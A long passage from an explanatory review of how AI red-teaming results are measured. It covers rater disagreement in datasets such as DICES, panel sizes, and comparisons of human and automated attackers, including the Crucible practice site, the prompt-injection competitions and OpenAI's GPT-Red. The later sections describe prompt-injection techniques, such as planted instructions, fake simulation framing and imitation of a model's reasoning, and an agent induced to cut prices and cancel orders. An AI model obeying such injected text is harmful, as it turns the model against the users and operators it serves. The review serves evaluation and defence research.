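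The same study then tried two newer judges, which gave attack success rates about 30% apart for both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. If that means percentage points, the judges disagreed on at least 30% of the conversations, so at least one of them was wrong on 15% or more. Human labels are needed to find out which one.

Other comparisons between judges are consistent with this. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that different judges' verdicts on the same replies were only moderately correlated, even when the judges were of a similar type. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that language models were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Validating a judge mostly on threats and slurs would therefore overstate its reliability when an attacker asks for what sounds like ordinary professional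 advice.

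## Who the raters are, and how many a conversation needs

When two or three annotators judge a conversation, their verdict might depend on who they are. To see how much verdicts vary, researchers at Google had dozens of people, and in one case more than a hundred, judge the same adversarial conversations.

### The DICES datasets

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of judgments about conversations with a chatbot. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. The conversations, none longer than five turns, came from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer.

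| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Raters per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |

Every rater judged every conversation in the smaller set. The team wanted equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. After removals, 104 raters remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Similar group sizes make the groups easier to compare, but they mean that the overall percentages don't estimate American opinion.

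Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A "yes" to any question made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the overall verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Under this rule, a rater who answered "yes" by mistake to 2% of the questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations "unsafe", if the mistakes were independent. Some of the disagreement in DICES may therefore come from the rule rather than from differing opinions about safety.

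In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. Recruiting more crowd raters would not close this gap, because it would only measure the crowd's view more precisely.

### One conversation and 104 raters

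In one of the conversations, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35 of the 104 raters called this safe, 61 called it unsafe and 8 were unsure. 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called it unsafe.

Most studies would have asked three people. If three are picked at random from the 96 who made up their minds, the chance that at least two say "safe" is:

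(35 × 34 × 33 + 3 × 35 × 34 × 61) / (96 × 95 × 94) = 0.30

About 30% of three-person panels would therefore return "safe", although nearly two-thirds of the decided raters said "unsafe".

People usually justify a majority vote by assuming that the conversation has a correct label and that each rater independently has the same chance p of finding it. Under these assumptions, three raters reach a correct majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 89.6% when p is 80%.

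| Raters on the panel | Correct majority, if each rater is right 80% of the time | Panels that call the lynching conversation "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 36% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 25% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 16% |

Larger panels help in both columns, but much more slowly in the right-hand one because the raters are more evenly divided. The split alone doesn't show why they disagree. The numbers would be much the same if the question were hard but had a correct answer, and each rater got it right only 64% of the time.

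A panel's verdict depends on who the raters are as well as how many there are. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters and 9 of the 25 White raters called the conversation unsafe. A panel of three Black raters would have an "unsafe" majority 79% of the time, compared with 29% for a panel of three White raters. Larger panels would make each group's result more consistent and widen the gap between the groups. A developer who recruits from only one group could therefore get a very stable label that another group would reject.

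Close splits are fairly common. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the 990 conversations, collected 40 ratings of each. For about a quarter of the conversations, both "safe" and "unsafe" received between 15 and 25 votes. On a 25–15 split, a random panel of three sides with the minority 31% of the time, and on an even split either verdict is equally likely. Because of these conversations alone, three-person panels would contradict the 40-person majority on roughly a tenth of the dataset.

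### Separating the rater, the group and the conversation

The gap between Black and White raters on one conversation is weak evidence of a general difference, because Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and several in a set of 350 would show a gap that large by chance. Homan and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian multilevel model to analyse all 101,286 verdicts that 252 raters gave on 1,340 conversations.

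Suppose that Ada calls half of her conversations unsafe and Ben calls a tenth of his unsafe. Ada may be stricter, or she may have read worse conversations. If other people also called half of Ada's conversations unsafe, the model attributes the difference mainly to the conversations. If they thought most of them were fine, it attributes the difference to Ada. And if people of Ada's age, race or gender are generally strict, it attributes part of her strictness to the group. In simplified form, the model gives each verdict a hidden score:

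score = baseline + conversation + rater + group + chance

A low score produces "safe", a middle one "unsure" and a high one "unsafe". The model is multilevel because it estimates the tendencies of individual raters and conversations together with those of groups. If there is little data on a rater, the model's estimate for that rater stays close to the average. The model is Bayesian because it combines prior assumptions with the data to give a probability for each possible size of an effect. This lets the researchers say, for example, that a gender difference has an 89% chance of existing but only a 38% chance of being large.

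The team added terms for raters who belong to two groups at once. A term for South Asian women, for instance, shows whether their ratings differ from what the separate figures for South Asian raters and for women would suggest.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so. Averaging over all Asian women would have hidden both results. Age was also related to the verdicts, though less strongly among East Asian and Black raters than among most other groups. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the age effect. In one passage, older raters give fewer "safe" ratings, and in another, younger raters are more likely to say "unsafe".

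Several of these findings are tentative. The model has no term for country, and many of the raters lived in India, so a difference between South Asian and White raters may partly be a difference between India and the US. Some groups were also very small, including the ten Indigenous raters. They seemed especially sensitive to serious harm, with their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rising from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. Among the less educated of these ten, the estimated odds of an unsafe rating were 3.12 times those of White raters, but the plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no difference.

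Combinations also did little to help the model predict verdicts. The full model accounted for about 60% of the variation with or without them, and much of that came from differences between individual raters and between conversations. A rater's race, gender and age are therefore a poor substitute for knowing how that person rates.

### Error or information

Researchers who treat disagreement among raters as error have good reasons. Many safety questions have answers that don't depend on who is asked, such as whether a claim is false or whether a recipe would produce a poison. When raters disagree on these questions, at least one of them is wrong, and it makes sense to find better-qualified raters or write clearer instructions. A developer also has to decide whether the chatbot may give the reply, even when raters disagree.

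Raters' inconsistency supports this view. The 40-rater study repeated its task after four months, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven contradicted at least ten of their earlier answers, and one contradicted 3,199. Ten changes are few for someone who answered thousands of questions, but a settled point of view can hardly explain 3,199. The task itself may also have confused people. In the lynching conversation, the chatbot's reply is innocuous without the user's message, so a rater who focused too narrowly on the reply could have called it safe.

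One reason to keep raters' disagreements is that a majority vote can discard the judgments of the people a chatbot might harm. Whether a remark is humiliating depends partly on how its targets receive it, so their judgments are direct evidence in a way that other people's are not. If a group makes up 13% of the rater pool, about two-thirds of random three-person panels will include no one from the group, and fewer than 5% will have a majority from it. Even when a label is correct by the standard of two-thirds of users, a developer has reason to care whether the other third would be indifferent or appalled.

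On this view, more ratings are useful because they measure the division among raters more precisely, and trying to eliminate that division would be a mistake. Training raters to give the same answer, as in the BeaverTails project, would raise agreement but hide how untrained users react.

Having raters repeat the task helps to distinguish careless mistakes from convictions, since careless mistakes should change from one session to the next and convictions should mostly persist. The test is imperfect because someone who always clicks "safe" is also consistent, as is someone who misunderstood the instructions in the same way both times. A better test would also check whether a gap between groups of raters reappears with new raters on conversations chosen in advance.

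The most informative experiment would be to explain the history of lynching to everyone who called the conversation safe, in case they didn't know it, and ask them to rate it again. If most of them changed their verdict, the original gap came largely from a difference in knowledge, and the Black raters had been better informed. If they understood the reference and still thought the reply acceptable, the disagreement would be about what a chatbot should be allowed to say. A difference between groups can therefore be a difference in accuracy, which neither view fully accounts for.

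DICES includes no such experiment, and in the dataset's paper Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. The present evidence suggests that both are common, so a team will lose real objections if it discards all disagreement and keep many mistakes if it discards none.

### Majorities, distributions and groups

The lynching conversation can appear in a safety report in several ways.

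| What is reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Unsafe |
| Distribution of verdicts | 59% unsafe, 34% safe, 8% unsure |
| Unsafe verdicts by race | 70% of Black raters, 36% of White raters |
| Unsafe verdicts by age | 67% of Generation X or older, 55% of Generation Z |
| Unsafe verdicts by gender | 61% of women, 55% of men |

A majority label is easy to act on and gives a simple attack success rate. But it treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous vote, which can change which of two chatbots looks safer. For example, every reply from one chatbot might strike 40% of raters as unsafe, while another chatbot gives one reply in ten that all raters find unsafe and nine that none do. By majority label, attacks succeed 0% of the time against the first and 10% against the second. By the average share of unsafe verdicts, the figures are 40% and 10%. Both calculations are correct, and a developer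 would want to know about both kinds of problem.

Reporting the distribution avoids the reversal but requires many more raters. If 60% of a population would call a reply unsafe, the share in a random panel of five typically differs from that figure by about 22 percentage points. With 100 raters, the difference is typically about 5 points. The distribution also depends on the mix of people recruited, and it doesn't show whether the objections come from one group or from across the population.

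Reporting by group does show this, but each group needs enough raters. With 23 Black raters, the 70% in the table is compatible with a true figure from about 49% to 84%. For the 25 White raters, the range is about 20% to 55%. Dividing raters by race, gender and age together leaves only a few people in each group, so more gaps appear by chance. Group figures can also make a group look unanimous, but nearly a third of the Black raters here did not call the reply unsafe.

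A later study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), recruited enough people to make finer comparisons. Its 630 raters, from 30 demographic groups, judged about 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them, and each image-prompt pair received about 32 ratings. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

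Groups defined by a combination of traits, such as ethnicity and age, were again more distinctive than broad categories. The team divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a score above 1 indicates a shared perspective. Black raters overall scored about 1.1, but the youngest Black raters scored 1.38. Young raters of all ethnicities together scored close to 1, so an analysis by age alone would have missed the perspective that young Black raters shared.

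The comparison with experts also differed from the one in DICES, where experts judged the conversations more strictly than the crowd did. For 25% of the images, the majority of five experts said "safe" and the more diverse raters said "unsafe", often because of stereotypes. Experts and the public seem to notice different problems, so neither group is consistently more cautious.

### Matching annotators to the group under attack

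If members of a group are better at recognising attacks on it, a developer can ask them directly instead of hoping that a random panel includes them. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind campaign that did this. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 adversarial conversations with one of the company's models, and 286 people annotated the conversations. Most participants did both jobs, though never on the same conversation, and the company paid participants by the hour so that they had no reason to rush.

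Software wrote each attacker's instructions by combining up to five elements: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the type of use to imitate, a topic of the attacker's choice and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a target group. Annotators for those two rules normally belonged to the target group. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

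The team also had some people from outside a group judge attacks on it, to see whether matching raters to the group made a difference. Group members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The outsiders' figure is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in a table, which also gives 41% each for hate speech and stereotypes. The true gap is therefore probably closer to 5 percentage points than to 15.

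| Rule | Members of the target group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they gave it more credit for disclaimers. This suggests that the two sets of annotators differed somewhat in their standards as well as in their strictness. Group members were about as successful as outsiders at attacking the model, and the difference was not significant.

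Two annotators judged each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained their choice. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating with reasons. The team kept all three ratings. Sharing the explanations is more useful than just adding a third vote, because the third person can see whether one annotator noticed something the other missed.

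Some disputes came from gaps in the rules. For example, annotators disagreed on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counted as a violation, and on whether the model was to blame when the attacker had tricked it. Clearer rules could settle these questions for every later conversation.

The two-point threshold misses some disagreements about whether the attack worked. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one point apart, so that pair of ratings doesn't go to an arbitrator.

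Detailed instructions also changed what STAR covered. Weidinger and colleagues took samples from STAR, Anthropic's campaign, a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference and conversations that real users had flagged, and sorted them into 20 themes. A quarter of the STAR sample concerned gender bias, as its instructions intended, and the sample was no more tightly clustered than those from the campaigns with open instructions. But neither STAR nor Anthropic's campaign closely matched what real users flagged. Advice and recommendations were the subject of 30% of the flagged conversations, about 1% of the STAR sample and less than 1% of the sample from Anthropic's campaign.

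### More conversations or more raters

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 conversations judged once each, or 10 conversations judged 100 times. For estimating an average, such as the share of verdicts that are "unsafe", a standard formula shows what each choice achieves:

variance = C / N + R / M + E / (N × K)

N is the number of conversations, K is the number of raters per conversation and M is the total number of raters. C measures how much conversations differ, R measures how much raters differ in strictness, and E measures the remaining disagreement. The formula assumes all raters do an equal share of the work. A lower variance means a more precise estimate.

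With a fixed budget, N × K stays the same, so the last term doesn't change. Adding conversations reduces the first term, and adding raters reduces the second. The most precise average therefore comes from rating many conversations once each, with as many different raters as possible. If one strict rater rates all 1,000 conversations, the estimate will be too high, and having that rater read more conversations won't correct it.

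A single rating can't show whether people agree about a conversation, and recent research on this trade-off mostly studies a question that depends on agreement. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two models that label conversations. One matched human opinion perfectly, and the other was a copy with some random noise added. They then looked for the cheapest set of human ratings that would reliably show which was better. Because the study compared automated judges, its results don't apply directly to comparing the safety of two chatbots.

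The answer depended on the measure of success. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) then repeated the exercise in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using a simulation that follows the same raters from one conversation to the next. The table gives the results for DICES-350 when the worse model had 30% noise.

| Simulation | What the models try to match | Ratings needed | Raters per conversation | Conversations |
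|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The most common label | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2025 | The distribution of labels | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| 2026 | The most common label | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| 2026 | The distribution of labels | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The newer study advises dataset builders to consider using more raters per conversation, because ignoring each person's habits makes results look more certain than they are. Accounting for those habits explains only part of the change in the third row. A version of the new simulation that didn't follow individual raters also needed 5,000 ratings and 40 raters per conversation, so the method of simulation must matter too. When the noise fell to 20%, the version that followed individual raters could not identify the better model by the most common label, even with 50,000 ratings.

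Other work from the same group gives similar advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that collecting as many as 100 per item could be the better use of a fixed budget. Korn and Welty's summary for practitioners, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), recommends more items to match the majority opinion, and more raters, often over ten per item, to capture the range of opinion. They say that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are split well between items and raters.

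Studies of other tasks have favoured fewer raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used Mechanical Turk workers to check explanations of what individual units in a neural network respond to, and settled on two raters for each of 90 inputs. These findings are compatible with the advice for DICES, because one or two ratings may be enough when people mostly agree or when only the average matters.

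The smallest budgets in the simulations would be risky for red-teaming. Six conversations can't represent thousands of different attacks, however many people read them, and would probably include no example of a rare failure. The simulations avoid this problem because they generate every conversation from the same statistical pattern.

A reasonable compromise is to give most conversations one rating and a random sample many more. With 3,000 ratings, a team could have 2,000 conversations rated once each, then have 50 more people rate each of 20 of them. The single ratings would estimate the average share of unsafe verdicts, and the larger panels would show how divided people are. The team should choose the 20 at random, because choosing only conversations that look controversial would exaggerate disagreement and miss those where the first rater overlooked something others would have noticed.

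## Human and automated attackers on the same targets

Researchers have used software to write attacks on chatbots for years, but they have seldom given people and software the same task. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another. In the DialoGPT study of the same year, Mehrabi and colleagues also wrote some attacks by hand. About 10% of these succeeded, which the team considered similar to the success rate of its automated attacks. This is weak evidence about crowd workers, because the human attackers were the researchers themselves, who knew the chatbot well.

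Larger comparisons have appeared since 2025, but they didn't use ordinary crowd workers either. Their human attackers were users of a site for practising attacks, or people competing for prizes.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They illustrate the first condition with an example from medicine. Comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be misleading, because more patients survive two years than three whatever the treatment. Studies of attacks often make a similar comparison when they give one attacker a single try at each goal and another attacker hundreds.

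Extra tries make a large difference. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 392 attempts it is 98%.

In a published comparison of two automated attacks, one succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%. The first attack drew 392 replies to each harmful request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising, while the second drew one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these figures can't show which attack is better.

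They also tested how well repetition works on its own. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests to the chatbot Llama 2 7B 50 times, using settings that made its replies vary widely, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply was judged harmful. In an earlier study that used the same requests, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88% against this chatbot, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repetition seems to have worked nearly as well as the best attack. Some of the requests labelled harmful were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which makes any attacker look more successful.

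The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard. In each row below, the average attempt has a 1% chance of success, but the chances are spread differently.

| Chance of success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 100 attempts each |
|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 63% |
| 10% in a tenth of the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 10% |
| 100% in one scenario out of 100, 0% in the rest | 1% |

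A rate per attempt is therefore not enough to calculate a rate per scenario. Attempts are also rarely independent, since a person or a program can use a failed attempt to improve the next one.

Errors by the judge can create a difference where none exists. If a judge detects a share d of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, and the true success rate is s, the measured rate will on average be:

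d × s + f × (1 − s)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, but it also applies to two attackers. Suppose both actually succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate for each. If the judge detects 90% of one attacker's successes and wrongly flags 30% of its failures, the measured success rate is 60%. If the figures for the other attacker are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. Automated attacks that add nonsense to a request may be prone to this problem, because they can draw garbled replies that some judges mistake for harmful ones.

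### Automation on a practice site

Crucible is a free site where people practise attacking AI systems by solving puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a chatbot guards a secret string of characters and the user tries to make it reveal the string. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program that sends them, and the site supplies sample code. Users range from casual visitors to people who make thousands of attempts.

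Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles, covering 400 days from February 2024. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried. In the table, each case is one user working on one puzzle.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
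| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automation and work by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

According to the paper, 5.2% of users automated their attacks. But the 347 automated cases are 5.2% of all cases, so this figure probably describes cases rather than users.

Users chose their own approach, so the gap of 22 percentage points does not measure the effect of automation. Someone who writes a program for a puzzle knows how to code and has decided to spend time on it, and might also have done better than average by hand. A visitor who types two messages and leaves counts as a manual failure.

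The team's method of identifying automation adds to the problem because it defined automation partly by persistence. The team first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these and other labels. The number of requests was the classifier's strongest predictor, and language models made the final decisions about doubtful sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would succeed 0.8% of the time and one of 472 attempts 38% of the time, even if the program's messages were no better than the person's.

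Software still has the advantage of being able to make hundreds of attempts. In one logged session, a program obtained the secret on its 614th attempt, with a request that contained a misspelt name, and few people would have continued that long.

Differences between the puzzles don't explain the gap. Users have more reason to automate hard puzzles, which should lower automation's overall success rate. Automated cases had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although some of these comparisons rest on only one or two automated cases.

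Among successful users, those who worked by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used automation. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of the two medians is nearly eight. Selection also affects this result, because users who solve a puzzle by hand within minutes have no reason to automate it. But people can sometimes find a shortcut. One user obtained the secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle game.

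An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning users to work with an automated tool or by hand. Without such an experiment, the Crucible log is better evidence that persistent, technically skilled users do well than that automation would help everyone else.

### Hundreds of contestants against one program

The closest comparisons of human and automated attackers involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Suppose a library's chatbot reads visitors' reviews before recommending a novel, and a prankster posts a review that includes an instruction to name the murderer in every recommendation. If the chatbot follows the instruction, the next reader who asks only for a recommendation will also learn the ending.

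The targets in these studies are mostly agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or editing files. A program can often check whether the agent took the harmful action, so judging whether an attack succeeded is more reliable than judging whether language is offensive. But the attacker usually plants a single text instead of holding a conversation, so the results may not apply to attacks that develop over several turns.

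*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used both people and software to test 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The human attackers were more than 500 contestants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text. The automated attacker was a search program in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results from 1 to 10. The program could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

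The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a particular model.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant among the three who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |
| The other two contestants who tried all 29 | below 69% |

In the top row, a scenario counts as broken if any contestant broke it. Up to about 500 people worked on each scenario, while the program had only one run. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. A crowd can therefore beat a program that is much better than a typical member of the crowd.

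Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and expect several independent runs to help the program considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run. Its progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so starting again would probably help more than continuing. They found that the contestants needed fewer queries, and the best used as few as 50. But this count appears to be per person, and 200 people making 50 queries each is 10,000 queries in total.

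The comparison with individuals is fairer, but it includes only three people, and the best of them differed from the program by only about two scenarios out of 29. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and Nasr and colleagues would have preferred everyone to make the same number of attempts on each.

The competition's success rates per attempt are even harder to interpret. Contestants attacked the same task with and without each defence. For five of the six models, attempts succeeded more often with PromptGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make a system easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who attacked each version and how. The prizes may have contributed. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest working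 attack on each challenge, so anyone who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and every version that worked raised the success rate.

### GPT-Red

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's attacking model, also called GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model.

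The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the training. The team started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and had it attack a varied group of models that were learning to resist at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked within the rules, and a defending model earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It could test a draft attack on the target and revise it based on the result before submitting a final version.

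The human attackers were again contestants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes their competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing the attack in its final reply. OpenAI took scenarios from this competition, removed the contestants' attacks and had GPT-Red, which had not trained on these scenarios, write new attacks.

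OpenAI doesn't give the number of practice attempts behind the 84%. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's success kept rising with more computation, so less computation would have given a lower figure. The contestants could practise too, and across the whole competition they made about four attempts for every attack they submitted for judging.

It is also unclear what the 13% measures. The announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while the paper refers to an average attack success rate. It is probably not the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a sample with at most nine successful attacks per model in each scenario. The sample includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 of the competition's 41 scenarios, or 32%. The 13% could be that share only if OpenAI used a narrower set of scenarios.

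More likely, 13% is the average success rate of the people's individual attacks. Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks that contestants submitted for judging succeeded, although the similarity may be a coincidence. If 13% is such an average, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with a typical human submission, whereas the 100% in the study by Nasr and colleagues is the combined result of hundreds of people.

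| | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 500 contestants | 464 contestants |
| Human success | 100% as a group, 75% for the best individual | 13%, probably an average over attacks |
| Software | A search program using existing models | A model trained to attack |
| Software's success | 69% | 84% |
| Software's budget per scenario | Up to 800 queries, one run | Not published |

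Both results can be right. They don't show whether GPT-Red would beat the best contestant or break every scenario that a large crowd could break.

Wallace and colleagues' other tests help explain GPT-Red's advantage. Without practice attempts, an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people. Its success rate rose considerably when it could test and revise its drafts, so practice accounts for part of the gap. Training accounts for another part, because GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of practice attempts. On ten separate data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

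GPT-Red also attacked a system in real use, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of the agent. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party testing alongside GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate. They also say that it has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on attempts to obtain forbidden content. Crowd workers wrote those kinds of attack for Facebook and Anthropic, so GPT-Red's result is least informative about the testing in which crowd workers have the longest record.

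### What public competitions add

Competitions let evaluators see how well a system resists people who adapt their attacks to it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that competitions are especially useful once models can resist the attacks in existing test sets. OpenAI's results support this. When the company replayed contestants' old attacks on GPT-5.6, a model trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, none of them worked. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks, still succeeded in a little under 4% of attempts.

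Organisers have therefore begun to repeat the exercise. Gray Swan, the company behind the 2025 competition, had held an earlier one, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the prompt-injection competition five more times between the first quarter of 2026 and August, and has since started a three-week contest with larger prizes. New scenarios and models keep the test relevant but make it harder to compare success rates between rounds.

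Even within one competition, the choice of unit can change how far apart two models appear.

| Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |

The attack success rate per attempt was 17 times as high against Gemini as against Claude, but the contestants broke fewer than three times as many scenarios on Gemini. The rate per attempt would matter more to an attacker who gets one chance, and the number of scenarios broken would matter more to one who can keep trying.

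Dziemian and colleagues tried to keep comparisons fair by hiding the models' names and changing their order for each contestant, so that famous models would not attract all the attention. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate.

Activity was much less balanced across attackers, with the 50 most active contestants accounting for about 88% of it, a similar concentration to that in Anthropic's campaign. A competition with hundreds of entrants may therefore reflect the skill and habits of a few dozen. Such a competition is a reasonable test against determined attackers, but a poor guide to what an average contestant can do, let alone an average crowd worker.

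### Diversity and coverage

An attacker can do well on one of success rate, diversity and coverage and badly on the others. Diversity is how much the attacks differ from one another, and coverage is how much of the range of possible harms and situations they reach. A single trick that works everywhere can produce a high success rate with little diversity.

Dziemian and colleagues grouped the competition's successful attacks by text similarity and found a set of 63 that followed nearly the same template, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation. All 63 came from one contestant. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, but for a developer looking for new weaknesses they are closer to one discovery than to 63 separate ones.

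Which model people attack also affects what they find. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on models they had not been written for. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that wants to find widely shared weaknesses may therefore learn more from a few successes against a strong model than from many against a weak one.

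Automated attackers can also settle on a narrow class of attacks, as an early one often did when Wallace and colleagues trained it against a single defending model. Training against several defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses, and many of the resulting attacks did not work on the other models. The team describes GPT-Red's attacks as diverse, but bases this mainly on reading examples. Nasr and colleagues also read through their search program's attacks and saw many disguises and formats, but no completely new strategy.

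People and software can also find the same kind of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering attacks that imitate the target model's private reasoning. Contestants in the 2025 competition used the same approach in nearly 14,000 attempts. Its success rate was 4.3%, the highest of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, while the lowest was 1.6%. Contestants chose their own strategies, so the difference may partly reflect who used each one.

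None of these comparisons tests whether people or software would notice more kinds of harm. The organisers chose the scenarios and defined success in advance, so attackers could not score by thinking of an entirely different danger. Wallace and colleagues suggest that people may still have the ability to do this. Crowd workers' record is mixed, since those in Anthropic's campaign found unexpected harms but missed code attacks.

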